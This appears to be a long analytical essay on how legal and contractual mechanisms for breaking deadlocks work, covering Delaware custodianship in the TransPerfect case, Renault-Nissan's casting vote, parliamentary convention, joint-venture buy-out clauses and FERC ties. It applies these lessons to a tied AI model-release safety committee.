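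The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale order 4–1 in February 2017. Seitz (2017) held for the majority in *Shawe v. Elting* that Shawe had waited too long to argue that section 226 does not allow a forced sale, then explained why the argument would have failed anyway. He read the section as making it only the custodian's default duty to keep the business going, and the disputed words as letting the court replace that duty. He added that selling the company whole would protect its employees and bring the owners more than selling its assets separately.

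Justice Valihura dissented. She wrote that a share is its owner's personal property, and that where Delaware's legislature has allowed owners to lose shares against their will, as in a merger, it has said so expressly. Section 226 contains no such language. The parties could not cite any earlier case in which a court had used the section to sell a company over a stockholder's objection. She also pointed out that the other exceptions in the same sentence concern businesses that are closing down. She concluded that the seven words might permit a closure but not the auction of a thriving company.

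Valihura thought the court could have appointed a temporary third director or added independent directors, and turned to stronger measures only if that failed. She relied on two earlier cases. In *Miller v. Miller* (2009), the court gave a custodian two years to break ties between equal owners and forbade any sale of the company's assets. In *Bentas v. Haseotes*, the court first ordered a stockholders' meeting, then appointed a custodian to look for a settlement. It did not order an auction until three years later, when both sides accepted that the company could not continue as it was.

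The majority replied that the court had tried milder measures, chiefly mediation. Valihura did not accept that, and she was right, because a mediator has no vote and so mediation could not show whether a tie-breaker would work. The majority was more persuasive about the limits of a third director, who can settle whether to hire somebody but can't easily stop a chief executive from hiring them in secret. In practice, the two sides were closer than their opinions suggest. Bouchard's interim arrangement was to last until the sale, which he did not approve until 2018. If Pincus served throughout, TransPerfect had a tie-breaking director for longer than the two years allowed in *Miller*.

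Some lawyers read the 2017 decision as expanding the courts' power to sell solvent companies. Cole Schotz's *Delaware Court Orders Sale of Solvent Company's Stock Despite Shareholder Objections* reports that the decision prompted a proposal for restrictive legislation.

Shawe, who had resisted the sale, eventually bought Elting's shares. This gave him the whole company and gave her the exit she had wanted since at least 2011. Bouchard had refused her request to bar Shawe from bidding, partly because Shawe might be the most logical buyer. Bouchard approved the sale on 15 February 2018 and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed it on 3 May, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global Inc* (2018). Valihura concurred because the 2017 ruling now bound the case, but the court noted that she stood by her dissent.

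The litigation had lasted four years. By the 2015 ruling, the court had already held a six-day trial and decided at least sixteen motions. The Shawes' side used eleven law firms during the case. The dispute also hurt staff. The accounts department lost three people in six months, and its manager could not replace them because Elting and Shawe had given him contradictory orders.

### When the deadlocked board runs a charity

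Section 226 also applies to charities. A Delaware nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation is normally a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024), "stockholders" in the general law means members and "board of directors" means the governing body, with some exceptions. Subsection (c) of Section 226 leaves little doubt that the section covers charities, because it requires anyone who seeks a custodian for a charitable nonstock corporation to give Delaware's attorney general a copy of the application within one week of filing it.

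Under that rule, the attorney general gets notice, but only members can apply. If a nonprofit's charter and bylaws do not identify its members, the members are those who may vote for its governing body, according to Fox Rothschild's *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Brings Clarity to Nonstock Corporations*. On many nonprofit boards, the directors elect their own successors. If the OpenAI Foundation works that way and its documents name no other members, its directors would be its members, and any one of them could apply. The third part of the director test, that the members have failed to end the division, would then add almost nothing, because the members would be the divided directors themselves.

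Once notified, the attorney general could take part in the case. In an April 2026 case about a small foundation, the Delaware Court of Chancery referred to the attorney general's long-standing duty to protect a charity's beneficiaries. The attorney general accepted the election of the foundation's only director but disputed when it took effect.

The court would have fewer remedies for a deadlocked charity than it had for TransPerfect. A charity has no shares that one faction could buy from the other at auction, and liquidating a working charity to settle an argument among its directors would be extreme. The natural choice would be a custodian who votes when the board is split, though Bouchard thought that remedy too burdensome as a permanent arrangement.

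### Whether one tied release vote is enough

If OpenAI's safety committee tied on whether to release a model and a member asked for a custodian, the application would almost certainly fail. The most basic reason is that section 226 concerns a divided board, and the full board can still act if it can take up the question itself or appoint another member to the committee.

If the full board ties as well, that one failed vote is still much less than what Elting proved, which was more than two years of disputes over money, staff and strategy. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022) advises that an applicant must generally show a deadlock that has lasted for a significant time and that milder means cannot resolve. The firm had represented Shawe, who argued for a high threshold, but the cases support its advice. In *Miller*, the court held that an even split between stockholders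 does not by itself justify dissolving a company or selling its only asset.

A fixed default weakens the application but doesn't rule it out. Under either an approval rule or a veto rule, everyone knows what happens after a tie. TransPerfect also had defaults, because without two votes it paid out no extra profits and bought no companies. The court still found a deadlock because the results of inaction were damaging the business. An application under section 226 therefore depends on the harm that follows from the default, and the injury must be to the corporation whose board is divided.

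That requirement raises a different problem under each rule. If a tie blocks a launch, the lost sales mainly hurt OpenAI's company, but the divided board is the nonprofit's. If a tie allows a dangerous launch, the public may suffer most. A director could reasonably argue that such a launch injures a charity whose purpose is to make AI safe and beneficial, but this stretches a test that courts have applied to customers, reputation and staff. A board that tied on every release for a year would have a much better case than one that tied once.

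Even with a good case, a court ruling would probably come too late. Elting asked for a custodian in May 2014 and got a ruling almost fifteen months later. According to Potter Anderson's *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, she also asked for a temporary custodian, but the court refused because she had not shown an urgent need for one with the trial only months away. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months of its predecessor. At that pace, the default outcome of a tied vote would have taken effect long before a court appointed anyone to break the tie.

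## Renault–Nissan and the casting vote on an equal board

Renault-Nissan B.V. (RNBV), a Dutch-registered company owned equally by the French carmaker Renault and the Japanese carmaker Nissan, set strategy for the two carmakers' alliance from 2002. Its articles of association gave Renault's chief executive a casting vote, whereas TransPerfect's owners, who also had equal power, had no way to break a tie.

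Each carmaker appointed five of RNBV's ten board members, according to Renault's *2020 Universal Registration Document*, a yearly report for investors. Renault's chief executive was the chairman and Nissan's was the vice-chairman. They had four votes each and the other eight members had one each, which gave each side eight votes. Decisions needed a simple majority and the chairman could break a tie, so Renault won if everybody voted with their own company. Nissan could win only if at least one of Renault's members voted with it or stayed away without sending a proxy.

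The casting vote covered only the matters that both companies had delegated to RNBV, but some of these were important. According to Renault, the board could adopt three-, five- and ten-year plans, approve plans for new products, and decide which engines, gearboxes and platforms (the common structures underneath different models) the companies would share. It also set principles of financial policy, such as how much to borrow. It could only make proposals on new joint subsidiaries, partnerships with other firms and strategic investments above $500 million, and either company was free to refuse them. Each company also kept control of its own operations, so even if a casting vote committed Nissan to a platform that Renault preferred, Nissan's own staff would still have to build cars on it.

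### A power that Renault apparently never used

The same document says that RNBV's decisions were in practice "always made by consensus between the two shareholders". If so, no chairman ever used the casting vote against Nissan. Renault had a reason to present the alliance as harmonious, but the complaints from Nissan that reached the press were about the structure, not any particular vote. The companies had another reason to agree, because Carlos Ghosn, Renault's chairman and chief executive, also chaired Nissan until November 2018.

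Nissan still objected to the arrangement. In October 2015 it gave the French government, Renault's largest shareholder, a three-page proposal for equal weight in joint decisions, according to a Reuters report summarised in domain-b's *Nissan seeks to break free of Renault control* (2015). Nissan also wanted more balanced shareholdings. Renault owned 43.4% of Nissan, while Nissan owned 15% of Renault and could not vote those shares. The dispute ended that December when Renault (2015) promised not to interfere in Nissan's governance, including its shareholders' decisions on appointing, dismissing and paying directors. The promise restricted how Renault could use its shares but left the casting vote in RNBV's articles.

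Nissan again sought more influence in the alliance after Ghosn's arrest in November 2018, although the power in dispute had apparently gone unused. It argued that the structure did not reflect its size and global sales, as Reuters' *Nissan seeks more power in Renault alliance; governments urge stability* reported. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, wanted to keep the rule that put Renault's chairman at the head of the alliance, according to BloombergQuint's *Nissan Seeking Curbs on Renault Choosing Board Members*.

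In March 2019 the companies created a new board that would decide by consensus. The Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi Alliance's *Jean-Dominique Senard, Chairman of Renault, Hiroto Saikawa, CEO of Nissan* (2019) named its four members: Renault's chairman, who would also chair the board, and the chief executives of Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi Motors, which had joined the alliance in 2016. The Truth About Cars' *Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi Alliance Seeks 'New Start'* (2019) quoted Saikawa, Nissan's chief executive, calling it "a true partnership on equal footing". Renault had two of the four seats, but this hardly mattered under a consensus rule, because a single objection could block a decision.

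The casting vote still formally existed. Renault explained that the new board had replaced RNBV in practice, but that RNBV still existed and supported the board on the delegated matters. The delegation was due to run until April 2022 unless the companies renewed it. Until then, if the board failed to reach consensus, Renault's chief executive could in principle have called a vote at RNBV, though this would have wrecked the new start both companies had just announced.

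A further agreement on shareholdings took effect in November 2023. Renault cut its directly held stake in Nissan to 15%, equal to Nissan's stake in Renault, and put its other Nissan shares into a French trust that stays neutral in most votes. Nissan gained the right to vote its shares in Renault. In a statement from Renault (2023), Nissan's chief executive, Makoto Uchida, welcomed the "equal footing", a phrase Saikawa had used four years earlier.

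### How an unused vote changes a bargain

A casting vote can affect decisions even when nobody uses it, because both sides negotiate knowing how a tie would end. Suppose Renault and Nissan have to choose a shared platform. Renault's design is worth 10 to Renault and 4 to Nissan, Nissan's design is worth 4 to Renault and 10 to Nissan, and a compromise is worth 8 to each. Having no shared platform is worth nothing to either. If a tie means no platform, each company can block the other's design, and the compromise is the likely result. If Renault can break the tie, it can get 10 by refusing to compromise. Nissan then gets 4 however it votes, so it may as well agree and ask for a favour elsewhere. The minutes record a consensus in both cases, so Renault's description of RNBV's usual practice reveals little about which company had more bargaining power.

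The casting vote is weaker if the winner needs the loser's help afterwards. If reluctant engineers at Nissan would reduce the value of an imposed design from 10 to 6, Renault does better with the compromise. The need for Nissan's help probably restrained Renault. It would restrain the chair of a release committee much less, because a company can launch a model without help from the members who voted against it, although they could resign in protest.

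European merger law reflects both halves of this argument. The European Commission's *Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008) explains which deals fall under its merger rules, and much depends on whether one company controls a business alone or several control it jointly. Joint control means each parent can block strategic decisions, so deadlock is possible. A veto counts even if its holder never uses it. If only one parent has a casting vote, the notice treats that parent as having sole control, because it does not need the other's agreement.

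The notice makes exceptions for casting votes of little practical importance. These include votes that a parent can use only after several rounds of arbitration and conciliation, or only in a very limited field. An exception may also apply if using the vote triggers a put option (a right to make the other side buy one's shares) at a serious financial cost, or if the parents depend on each other so heavily that neither would risk using it. RNBV's best claim to an exception would have been mutual dependence, since the vote covered long-term plans, not just a very limited field, and Renault's description of the board includes no compulsory conciliation.

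Renault had influence through its shareholding as well as the casting vote. The notice cites the Commission's 1999 decision on Renault and Nissan in its discussion of minority shareholders who have sole control because they can expect to win votes at shareholders' meetings. That decision came three years before RNBV received its powers. Nissan complained about the shareholdings and the casting vote together, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

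A release committee could adopt the exceptions as safeguards. Its rules could let the chair break a tie only after a second meeting and another set of tests, or only on the conditions of a launch, not on the launch itself. They could also discourage use of the vote, for instance by requiring the chair to publish written reasons. That would be a much smaller burden than a put option, but a chair who expects the public to read an explanation has some reason to look for a compromise first.

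### British and Delaware defaults

The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares* apply to a British company of that kind unless it adopts its own articles, so its chair can have a casting vote without anyone having chosen that rule. Under article 13, whoever chairs a directors' meeting, whether the regular chairman or a stand-in, can break a tie with a casting vote. If two equal owners keep this article, whichever of them supplies the chair has an advantage, even if only for one meeting. The chair has no casting vote if the company's articles exclude the chair from the quorum or the vote on that decision, as the articles may when there is a conflict of interest.

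Delaware's default is the opposite, since a director has a second vote only if the certificate of incorporation grants one. *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* involved a company that sold gloves in the United States. The Austrian rubber company Semperit and its Thai partner, Sri Trang, each chose four of the company's eight directors. Their joint venture agreement gave the chairman, who came from Semperit's side, a casting vote on all but a few matters, such as large asset sales. The company repeated this rule in its bylaws but not in its certificate, where Delaware law required it.

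In January 2015 the chairman, Thomas Fahnemann, used his casting vote to raise the royalty the company paid Semperit for its trademark. The royalty had started at $10 a year, and the new rate was 1.75% of net sales, or about $2.6 million on 2013 sales. A consultant had valued the trademark at 2%, so the rate was not obviously unfair, but Semperit's chairman had broken a tie in favour of paying Semperit. One of Sri Trang's directors sued the next day.

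In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2015) of the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the director had a colourable (non-frivolous) claim that the bylaw and the royalty decision were both void. Semperit's side objected that Sri Trang was using a technicality to escape a bargain it had made. Laster left that argument for a trial, so his opinion is not a final ruling on the bylaw. He was firm, however, that the statute requires unequal voting powers to appear in the certificate.

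On Laster's reading, the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's nonprofit could give Zico Kolter a second vote, but the bylaws and the unpublished written consent of September 2024 could not do so by themselves. Delaware corporations file their certificates with the state, so outsiders can obtain a copy and check it for a casting vote.

Laster refused to hold an urgent hearing on an injunction, partly because a later payment could make up for any royalty wrongly paid. A director who challenged the release of a dangerous model would have a better case for urgency, since money could not undo the release. Laster also held that directors may sue in their own right when a colleague uses more voting power than the law allows. A member of a release committee who lost to an invalid casting vote could therefore sue without waiting for the lasting deadlock that section 226 requires.

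Even a valid casting vote is useless if the other side can prevent the meeting. Semperit and Sri Trang also shared a glove manufacturer in Thailand. Semperit's chairman had a casting vote there too, but Sri Trang's directors stayed away from board meetings. European Rubber Journal's *Thai JV ruling favour Semperit* (2016) reported that arbitrators ruled they could not block decisions or the casting vote this way. On a release committee of four with a quorum of three, two opponents of a launch could defeat the chair's casting vote by walking out.

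The partners ended the venture in January 2017. Semperit took over the American company and received $167.5 million in compensation, while Sri Trang took the Thai glove factories (Semperit, 2017). They had other disputes too, so the casting vote may have been as much a symptom of a failing partnership as a cause. But even with it, they ended up in the arbitration and lawsuits that a tie-breaking rule is supposed to prevent.

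### Speaker Denison's rule

The Speaker of Britain's House of Commons chairs its debates, and votes only to break ties. By convention the Speaker votes to allow more discussion or, if that is impossible, to leave things as they are, regardless of which side has the better argument. The convention is named after John Evelyn Denison, who in July 1862 supported a bill as the Commons had passed it when members tied over a change made by the House of Lords.

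A Speaker followed that example in November 1976, after three ties over Lords amendments in one evening. The Speaker's explanation to the House the next day is in Hansard (1976), the official record of debates. The Speaker's discretion is absolute in law, but in practice the Speaker tries not to make the House's decision final and does not consider whether the government or the opposition will benefit. An earlier Speaker made the same point in Hansard (1974), answering a widespread claim that the chair had given its casting votes "for the Government". The votes had gone against amendments to a bill, and would have gone against the government's own amendments too, because a change needs a real majority.

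The *Canadian Parliamentary Review* describes this kind of vote as a way of deferring to the other members. It works much like a fixed default, favouring one option instead of one member. A chair who may vote either way can weigh the evidence, but everybody has a reason to lobby the chair, and the side that expects the chair's support has less reason to compromise. If a rule binds the chair, lobbying is pointless and whoever prefers the existing position has the advantage.

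The rule's principles can conflict, as the Speaker admitted in 1976, so it is harder to apply to AI releases than it looks. The table compares a chair who keeps the question open with one who refuses any motion that lacks a majority.

| Tied motion | Chair keeps the question open | Chair refuses any motion without a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a first release | held | held |
| Stop a planned release | held | released |
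| Require a new safeguard before a planned release | release waits for the safeguard | released without it |
| Withdraw a model already in use | no clear answer | stays in use |

In the second row, voting to stop the release keeps the question open, since the committee can approve the model next month but cannot recover copies that users have downloaded. The Commons convention puts further discussion first and requires a majority only when no further discussion is possible. A chair who followed it faithfully would therefore usually hold a new model back, even under a veto rule. But a chair who wanted to launch could cite only the majority requirement, so a company should write down which result it intends.

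Company chairs also differ from the Speaker because they have already voted as members. A chair who voted for a release might have to use the casting vote to defeat it. The two votes are consistent, because the first expresses an opinion and the second applies a rule, but they would look strange in the minutes. A company could get the same result more simply by abolishing the casting vote and setting a default outcome for ties.

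### Choosing the chair

A chief executive is the worst choice for a free casting vote on releases. Chief executives can usually hold a model back without the committee's help, because they run the company that would launch it. The extra vote therefore adds to their power mainly when they want to release a model that half of the committee considers unsafe. Under an approval rule, it largely removes the protection a tie would otherwise give. Chief executives may well know the product best on the committee, but they can share that knowledge without a second vote.

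Excluding people with conflicts of interest would not reliably solve this. Fahnemann's side stood to receive the royalty, so the conflict was easy to see. But a chief executive's interest in a successful launch is part of the job, and a company could argue that it is not a conflict. A rule that requires the chief executive to vote for holding the model is safer, because what the chief executive stands to gain would then hardly matter.

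An independent director has less to gain from a launch, so the case for giving one a free vote as chair is stronger. Kolter, for example, does not sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. But a part-time director depends on the company's staff for test results and may find it hard to refuse a launch date the whole company has been working towards. A free vote is best suited to decisions the committee can correct, such as whether to extend a small trial on the company's own servers. The case for binding the chair is much stronger for the first release of a model that people can download.

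Binding an outside expert would waste the expertise that justified the appointment. If the expert votes only on ties, as the Speaker does, the four ordinary members remain equal and the expert has no earlier vote to defend. An expert who hopes for more work from the company may still be biased towards release, while one who fears public blame for a disaster may be too reluctant to approve it, since few people will notice if a harmless model never appears. In Delaware, only directors can sit on a board committee, so the company would have to put the expert on its board, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano, or set up a separate panel by contract.

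Whoever appoints the chair also has some influence over how ties are broken, which is why the French government cared about who led the alliance. A committee that splits 2–2 over releases may also split 2–2 over its chair, particularly if members know the chair will have a casting vote. The full board could instead appoint the chair for a fixed term, before the committee has a particular model to consider. It should name a deputy at the same time, because the chair's illness on launch day could otherwise start the same argument.

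## Escalation and buy-out clauses in joint ventures

In almost every 50/50 joint venture, both owners have to agree to the important decisions, so each can block the other. Ankura's *Who's in Charge* (2020), a consultancy's review of 30 such contracts, found that 80% referred disputes to more senior managers. Binding arbitration appeared in 57% of the contracts and non-binding mediation in 17%, and 27% let the partners end the venture or buy each other out if the deadlock lasted.

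### A budget the partners cannot agree on

Suppose A and B own a factory equally and appoint the same number of directors. B wants to raise the annual budget from $100 million to $130 million to add a production line, and A wants no increase. Lawyers negotiate deadlock clauses separately for each venture, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Joint Ventures 2025* (2025), so the steps below come from several published contracts.

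The partners first have to establish that they are deadlocked. One clause in Law Insider's online collection *Common use of Deadlock Clause in Contracts* requires the board to fail to decide at three successive meetings, each with a quorum. If the board meets every three months, the third failure comes six months after the first. If the quorum needs directors from both sides, one partner could delay it further, because a meeting that its directors skip does not count. Another clause that Law Insider reproduces prevents this by also treating a failure to vote for lack of a quorum as a deadlock.

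After the third meeting, either partner can send the other's chief executive a written notice of the deadlock and the issue behind it. Unlike the directors, the chief executives can bargain over the companies' whole relationship. A's chief executive might accept the production line in return for cheaper parts from B. One contract gives the senior officers 30 days to agree, after which the matter counts as "not approved". Under that rule, B doesn't get its production line unless the contract provides a further step.

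If that step is arbitration, the arbitrator's powers affect what the partners ask for. One of Ankura's 30 contracts used "baseball" arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal unchanged. Under that rule, B would have a reason to ask for $115 million instead of $130 million, because an arbitrator who thought $130 million excessive would have to choose A's figure.

The contract also needs to name someone who can resolve the deadlock. *Shotguns and Deadlocks* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) cites a New York company whose owners had agreed to refer deadlocks to a named rabbi or, failing that, to a person chosen by a rabbinical council. One owner later argued that the council did not exist.

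Meanwhile the factory has to pay its staff. In 30% of the contracts that Ankura reviewed, last year's budget carries over until the partners agree on a new one, sometimes with an increase for inflation. This keeps the business running, but it favours A, which gets the budget it wanted for as long as the talks last, while B goes without production from the new line.

A carried-over budget can work against the more cautious partner. If last year's $100 million included $20 million for a new roof, a clause that repeats the total gives the managers $20 million that nobody has approved for this year. A new venture has no earlier budget to repeat, so Ankura suggests that the owners agree on a plan for the first two to five years before they start.

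### Naming a price

If talks fail, some contracts let one partner buy the other out. In a "Russian roulette" clause, one partner names a price for half of the company and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. In a "Texas shoot-out", both submit sealed bids and the higher bidder buys. The names vary, and *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) uses "Texas Shootout" for the first kind. In a case the paper quotes, a US judge explained the appeal of the first kind by saying that the risk of having to buy or sell "keeps the first mover honest".

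Suppose half of the factory is worth $50 million to A, who could run it more cheaply alone, and $40 million to B. A names a price of $41 million. B would lose $1 million by buying at that price and gain $1 million by selling, so B sells, and A gains $9 million. If B had moved first and known A's valuation, B could have named $49 million, and A would have bought. Naming the price therefore helps a partner who knows what the company is worth to the other.

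A partner who has to guess the other's valuation can lose the company. If the half is really worth $45 million to B, B will buy at A's price of $41 million, and the factory will go to the partner who values it less.

The clause also depends on B being able to pay. If A knows that B cannot raise the money, A can name $31 million. B would rather buy at that price but may have to sell, losing $9 million while A gains $19 million. The usual protection is to give the partner time to borrow, and Brooks and colleagues report that practitioners consider 30 to 60 days reasonable. One clause in Law Insider's collection gives the buyer only 20 days to pay and treats a partner who fails to answer in time as having agreed to the offer.

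Even a partner with money may remain liable for a venture's debts after using an exit clause. Matt Haley and Greg Talcott owned equal shares in a company that held the land under a Delaware restaurant, and both had personally guaranteed its $720,000 loan. Their contract had an exit clause, but using it would not have released Haley from his guarantee. In 2004 a Delaware court found the clause inadequate for that reason and ordered the company dissolved.

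Equal partners can in theory avoid the problem of guessing. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) assume that each partner knows only their own valuation, that the valuations are independent draws from the same range, and that everybody can pay. They prove that equal partners can then always use a bidding game in which the company goes to whoever values it most and no partner expects to lose by taking part. With two equal partners, the higher bidder gets the company and pays the other the difference between the two bids.

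Equal shares help because a partner with a middling valuation does not know whether they will end up buying or selling, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating that valuation. A sole owner knows they can only sell, so they have a reason to ask for too much. If all valuations in the range are equally likely, the game works for two partners as long as neither owns more than about 79% of the company. More familiar sealed-bid auctions can also work, but only if the shares are nearly equal.

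The guarantee that nobody expects to lose applies only before the partners open the bids. Suppose the whole factory is worth $100 million to A and $80 million to B, as in the example above, and each knows only that the other's valuation is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million. Each partner's best bid is the square of their valuation divided by 200, with both figures in millions, so A bids $50 million and B bids $32 million. A takes the factory and pays B $18 million for a half that B valued at $40 million. Before the partners opened the bids, B had a four-in-five chance of winning and could expect to end up with about $49 million. Partners might reasonably refuse a clause that is fair only on average, because they expect to use it only once.

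### Who should move first

The experiments concern a different problem, where the company would be worth the same to either partner but only one knows its value. The informed partner might manage the business while the other supplies the money.

Partners who have a choice tend to avoid naming a price at which the other partner must either buy or sell. Brooks and colleagues illustrate the reason with a company that is worth nothing while the partners stay together and $2 if one of them owns it all. The best buy-or-sell price for A to name is $1, which divides the gain equally. But if A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, A can offer a penny for B's half, and B should accept because the alternative is to remain in a worthless partnership. A buy-or-sell offer removes that alternative, so A loses the bargaining power that came from it.

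To test this, they paired 116 students at the University of Alberta as equal owners of an imaginary company. Under joint ownership, the company had a 75% chance of being worth 150 tokens and a 25% chance of being worth 400. Having a single owner would raise its value by 100 tokens. One player could offer to buy, offer to sell, or name a two-way price, choosing from six amounts. When both players knew the company's value, only 6% of offers were two-way if the value was low and 9% if it was high. When only the responder knew the value, 16% of offers were two-way. Two-way offers were most common when only the player making the offer knew the value, at 38% if it was low and 28% if it was high.

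The one-way offers often failed. Even when both players knew the value, 15% of pairs stayed in the less valuable partnership, perhaps because some players refused offers they thought unfair. When only the responder knew the value and it was high, 51% of pairs stayed. The most common offer in that condition was 105 tokens for a half that was worth 200 even under joint ownership, and every player who knew this refused the offer.

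Landeo and Spier then made the two-way price compulsory in an experiment with 62 students. In half the sessions the informed partner had to name the price, and in the other half the uninformed partner did. The values below include the 100 tokens that a single owner adds.

| Value of the company | Partner who named the price | Equal splits | Average received by the uninformed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
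| 250 | Informed | 60% | 137 |
| 250 | Uninformed | 82% | 113 |
| 500 | Informed | 40% | 258 |
| 500 | Uninformed | 7% | 139 |

Landeo and Spier conclude that the informed partner should name the price, emphasising the difference between split rates of 40% and 7%. The split rates alone are weaker evidence than that comparison suggests. Uninformed partners usually named 125 tokens, which is exactly fair for the cheaper company, and that company came up about three times in four. Across both values, equal splits were slightly more common when the uninformed partner named the price, at about 63% against 55%. The payments support the advice better, because at either value the uninformed partner received more on average when the informed partner named the price. A Canadian court has followed the same principle, ordering the partner best placed to value a business to make the first offer.

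Most contracts do not say which partner must name the price. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) tested the effect of this with 36 students by letting either partner name it. In 24% of cases neither did, so the deadlock continued. Among the pairs that separated, 10% divided the value equally, compared with 28% when the informed partner had to name the price. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one session of each kind, but the players' reluctance matches what lawyers report. In a survey of 33 property investment companies cited by Brooks and colleagues, all had shotgun clauses in their contracts, and 82% said the clauses were rarely or never used.

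Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, argue that a Texas shoot-out clause can prevent a premature break-up even if it is never used, because partners cannot put probabilities on how it would turn out.

### How equal ventures perform

Equal ownership seems to be common in joint ventures despite the fear of deadlock. Brooks and colleagues cite research on American joint ventures formed between 1985 and 2000, in which more than 70% of those with two partners had a 50/50 split. Among the 600 largest joint ventures formed worldwide since 1990, Ankura found that equal ventures were the most common type and lasted longer on average than ventures with unequal or multiple owners. It also cites a 1991 analysis of 49 cross-border ventures, in which equal ventures were more likely to meet their partners' objectives than unequal two-partner ones.

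This is thin evidence that equal votes help a business. Companies that already trust each other may be more willing to share control equally, and a venture may last because neither partner can leave. But a lack of exit clauses cannot easily explain why equal ventures outlast unequal two-partner ones, since 28% of the unequal contracts in Ankura's database allow an exit after a deadlock, almost the same share as among equal ones. The figures still suggest that two sides who can block each other often work together for years. They are weaker evidence about a safety committee, whose members share no profits to reward agreement.

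### Clauses that suit a safety committee

A time limit is the easiest of these devices to copy. Three quarterly meetings would be far too slow for OpenAI's release schedule, but 30 days might be workable. The rules must also set a default outcome for when the time runs out. The model is not released if the default is non-approval. If silence counts as agreement, as in the 20-day buy-out clause, the model is released when the committee misses its deadline, which turns an approval rule into a veto rule. In both cases, the half of the committee that prefers the default can wait for the deadline to pass.

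The carried-over budget has a useful equivalent for model updates. If a committee splits 2–2 over a new version, users could keep the last version it approved, and the company would lose only the improvement. The rule does not help with a first release, which has no approved predecessor. It is harmful when members disagree about whether the version already in use is dangerous, because that version stays in use while they argue.

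An outside expert can help when the split is over a question that further work could answer, such as whether a safeguard stops a particular attack. As with a chair, the company should choose the expert in advance. Baseball arbitration might also work. Each half of the committee would submit a plan, and the expert would have to pick one without changing it. Supporters of a launch would then have a reason to offer strong safeguards, and opponents would have a reason to propose a short delay for specific tests instead of an indefinite one.

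Ankura describes an aerospace venture with an independent director who votes only on whether a business opportunity falls within the venture's scope. A similar person could decide which models need the committee's review. That would take the decision away from the managers who want to launch the models. Leaving it with them was the weakness in OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft.

Other methods from joint ventures would do harm in an AI safety committee. Chief executives can settle a budget dispute by trading concessions, but a member who accepts a risky launch in exchange for a delay to another model has not made the launch any safer. About 12% of equal ventures have "sole risk" clauses, which let one partner pursue an investment alone if it also bears the liabilities. This works for a separate oil well, but a developer that releases a model alone exposes other people to the risk.

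Buy-outs do not transfer to safety committees, because members own no stake to sell. If the company paid an opponent of a launch to resign, a 2–2 split would become a 2–1 vote for release, and the people at risk from the model would receive nothing. Only the reasoning behind the clause is worth keeping. A partner names a fair price when they do not know whether they will be buying or selling. Similarly, a committee can set the pass mark for a safety test before anyone has seen the results, when neither side knows which of them the mark will help.

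### When referral undoes a block

Referring a dispute upwards is the most common step in joint ventures and the one most likely to go wrong in a safety committee. When A and B refer a budget dispute to their two chief executives, each side still has one representative, so A can still refuse. But if a tied committee refers a launch to the company's board, the board can decide by majority, and the two members who opposed the launch can no longer block it.

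The table shows the effect on a 2–2 split, assuming that the model stays in the laboratory until the board has voted.

| Committee's rule | No referral | Board favours release | Board opposes release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | held | released | held |
| Veto rule | released | released | held |

Under an approval rule, referring a tie to the board can only turn a blocked launch into a release, while under a veto rule it can only stop a launch that would otherwise have gone ahead. If the board reliably favours launching, the two rules produce the same result, so a company that advertises an approval rule in practice has a veto rule with a delay. Supporters of a launch then need two of the four votes instead of three, so they have less reason to accept extra safeguards to win over a third member. An undecided member may also vote for release just to create a tie and leave the decision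 to the board.

A board can behave this way without being reckless, because its members see the effects of delay directly, in lost sales and impatient investors, but get the evidence of danger from a committee that could not agree about it.

Referring ties to the board still has some merit, because otherwise two members can block a harmless model for a poor reason, and directors who would have to answer for a disaster may be more cautious than the committee. A company could keep some of that benefit by letting the board order new tests, add a member to the committee or send the question back, while still requiring three committee votes for release. If the board can add a member, it could decide the result by choosing the fifth member after a 2–2 split, which the company could prevent by naming a reserve member in advance.

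## Ties at the US energy regulator that approve rates and block pipelines

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity rates and interstate gas pipelines in the United States. If its members split 2–2, a new electricity rate takes effect, but a company cannot build a new pipeline. Congress fixed both outcomes in advance, so members don't refer the dispute to a higher authority, as partners in a joint venture might.

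FERC has five seats, so it should rarely tie when all are filled. Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints its members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A member whose term has expired can stay until a successor takes office, but not beyond the end of that session of Congress. If the Senate has not confirmed anybody by then, the seat is empty, and the remaining four members may well be split evenly between the parties. A member can also leave early, as Willie Phillips did when he resigned in April 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)*). Three members make a quorum, and a motion needs a majority of those present. The chairman has only one vote, so nobody can break a tie.

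### Who needs the third vote

Section 205 of the Federal Power Act covers changes to electricity rates and to the rules that affect them. A utility files a change, normally with 60 days' notice, and the change then takes effect unless FERC stops it. FERC can suspend the change for up to five months while it holds a hearing. If the hearing takes longer, the new rate takes effect, but FERC can later order the utility to refund any unjustified increase with interest. FERC needs a majority to stop or suspend a change or to order a refund, so after a tie customers lose both the chance to have the rate stopped and this route to a refund.

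Section 206 covers rates already in force. A customer can complain about a rate, or FERC can open a case itself, but whoever challenges the rate has to prove that it is unlawful. Both sections test whether a rate is "just and reasonable", but a tie lets the new rate take effect under section 205 and leaves the existing rate in place under section 206.

A rate that takes effect through a tie under section 205 becomes the existing rate, so a later tie under section 206 would leave it in place. Two commissioners can therefore let a new rate take effect and then keep it in force without the support of a third.

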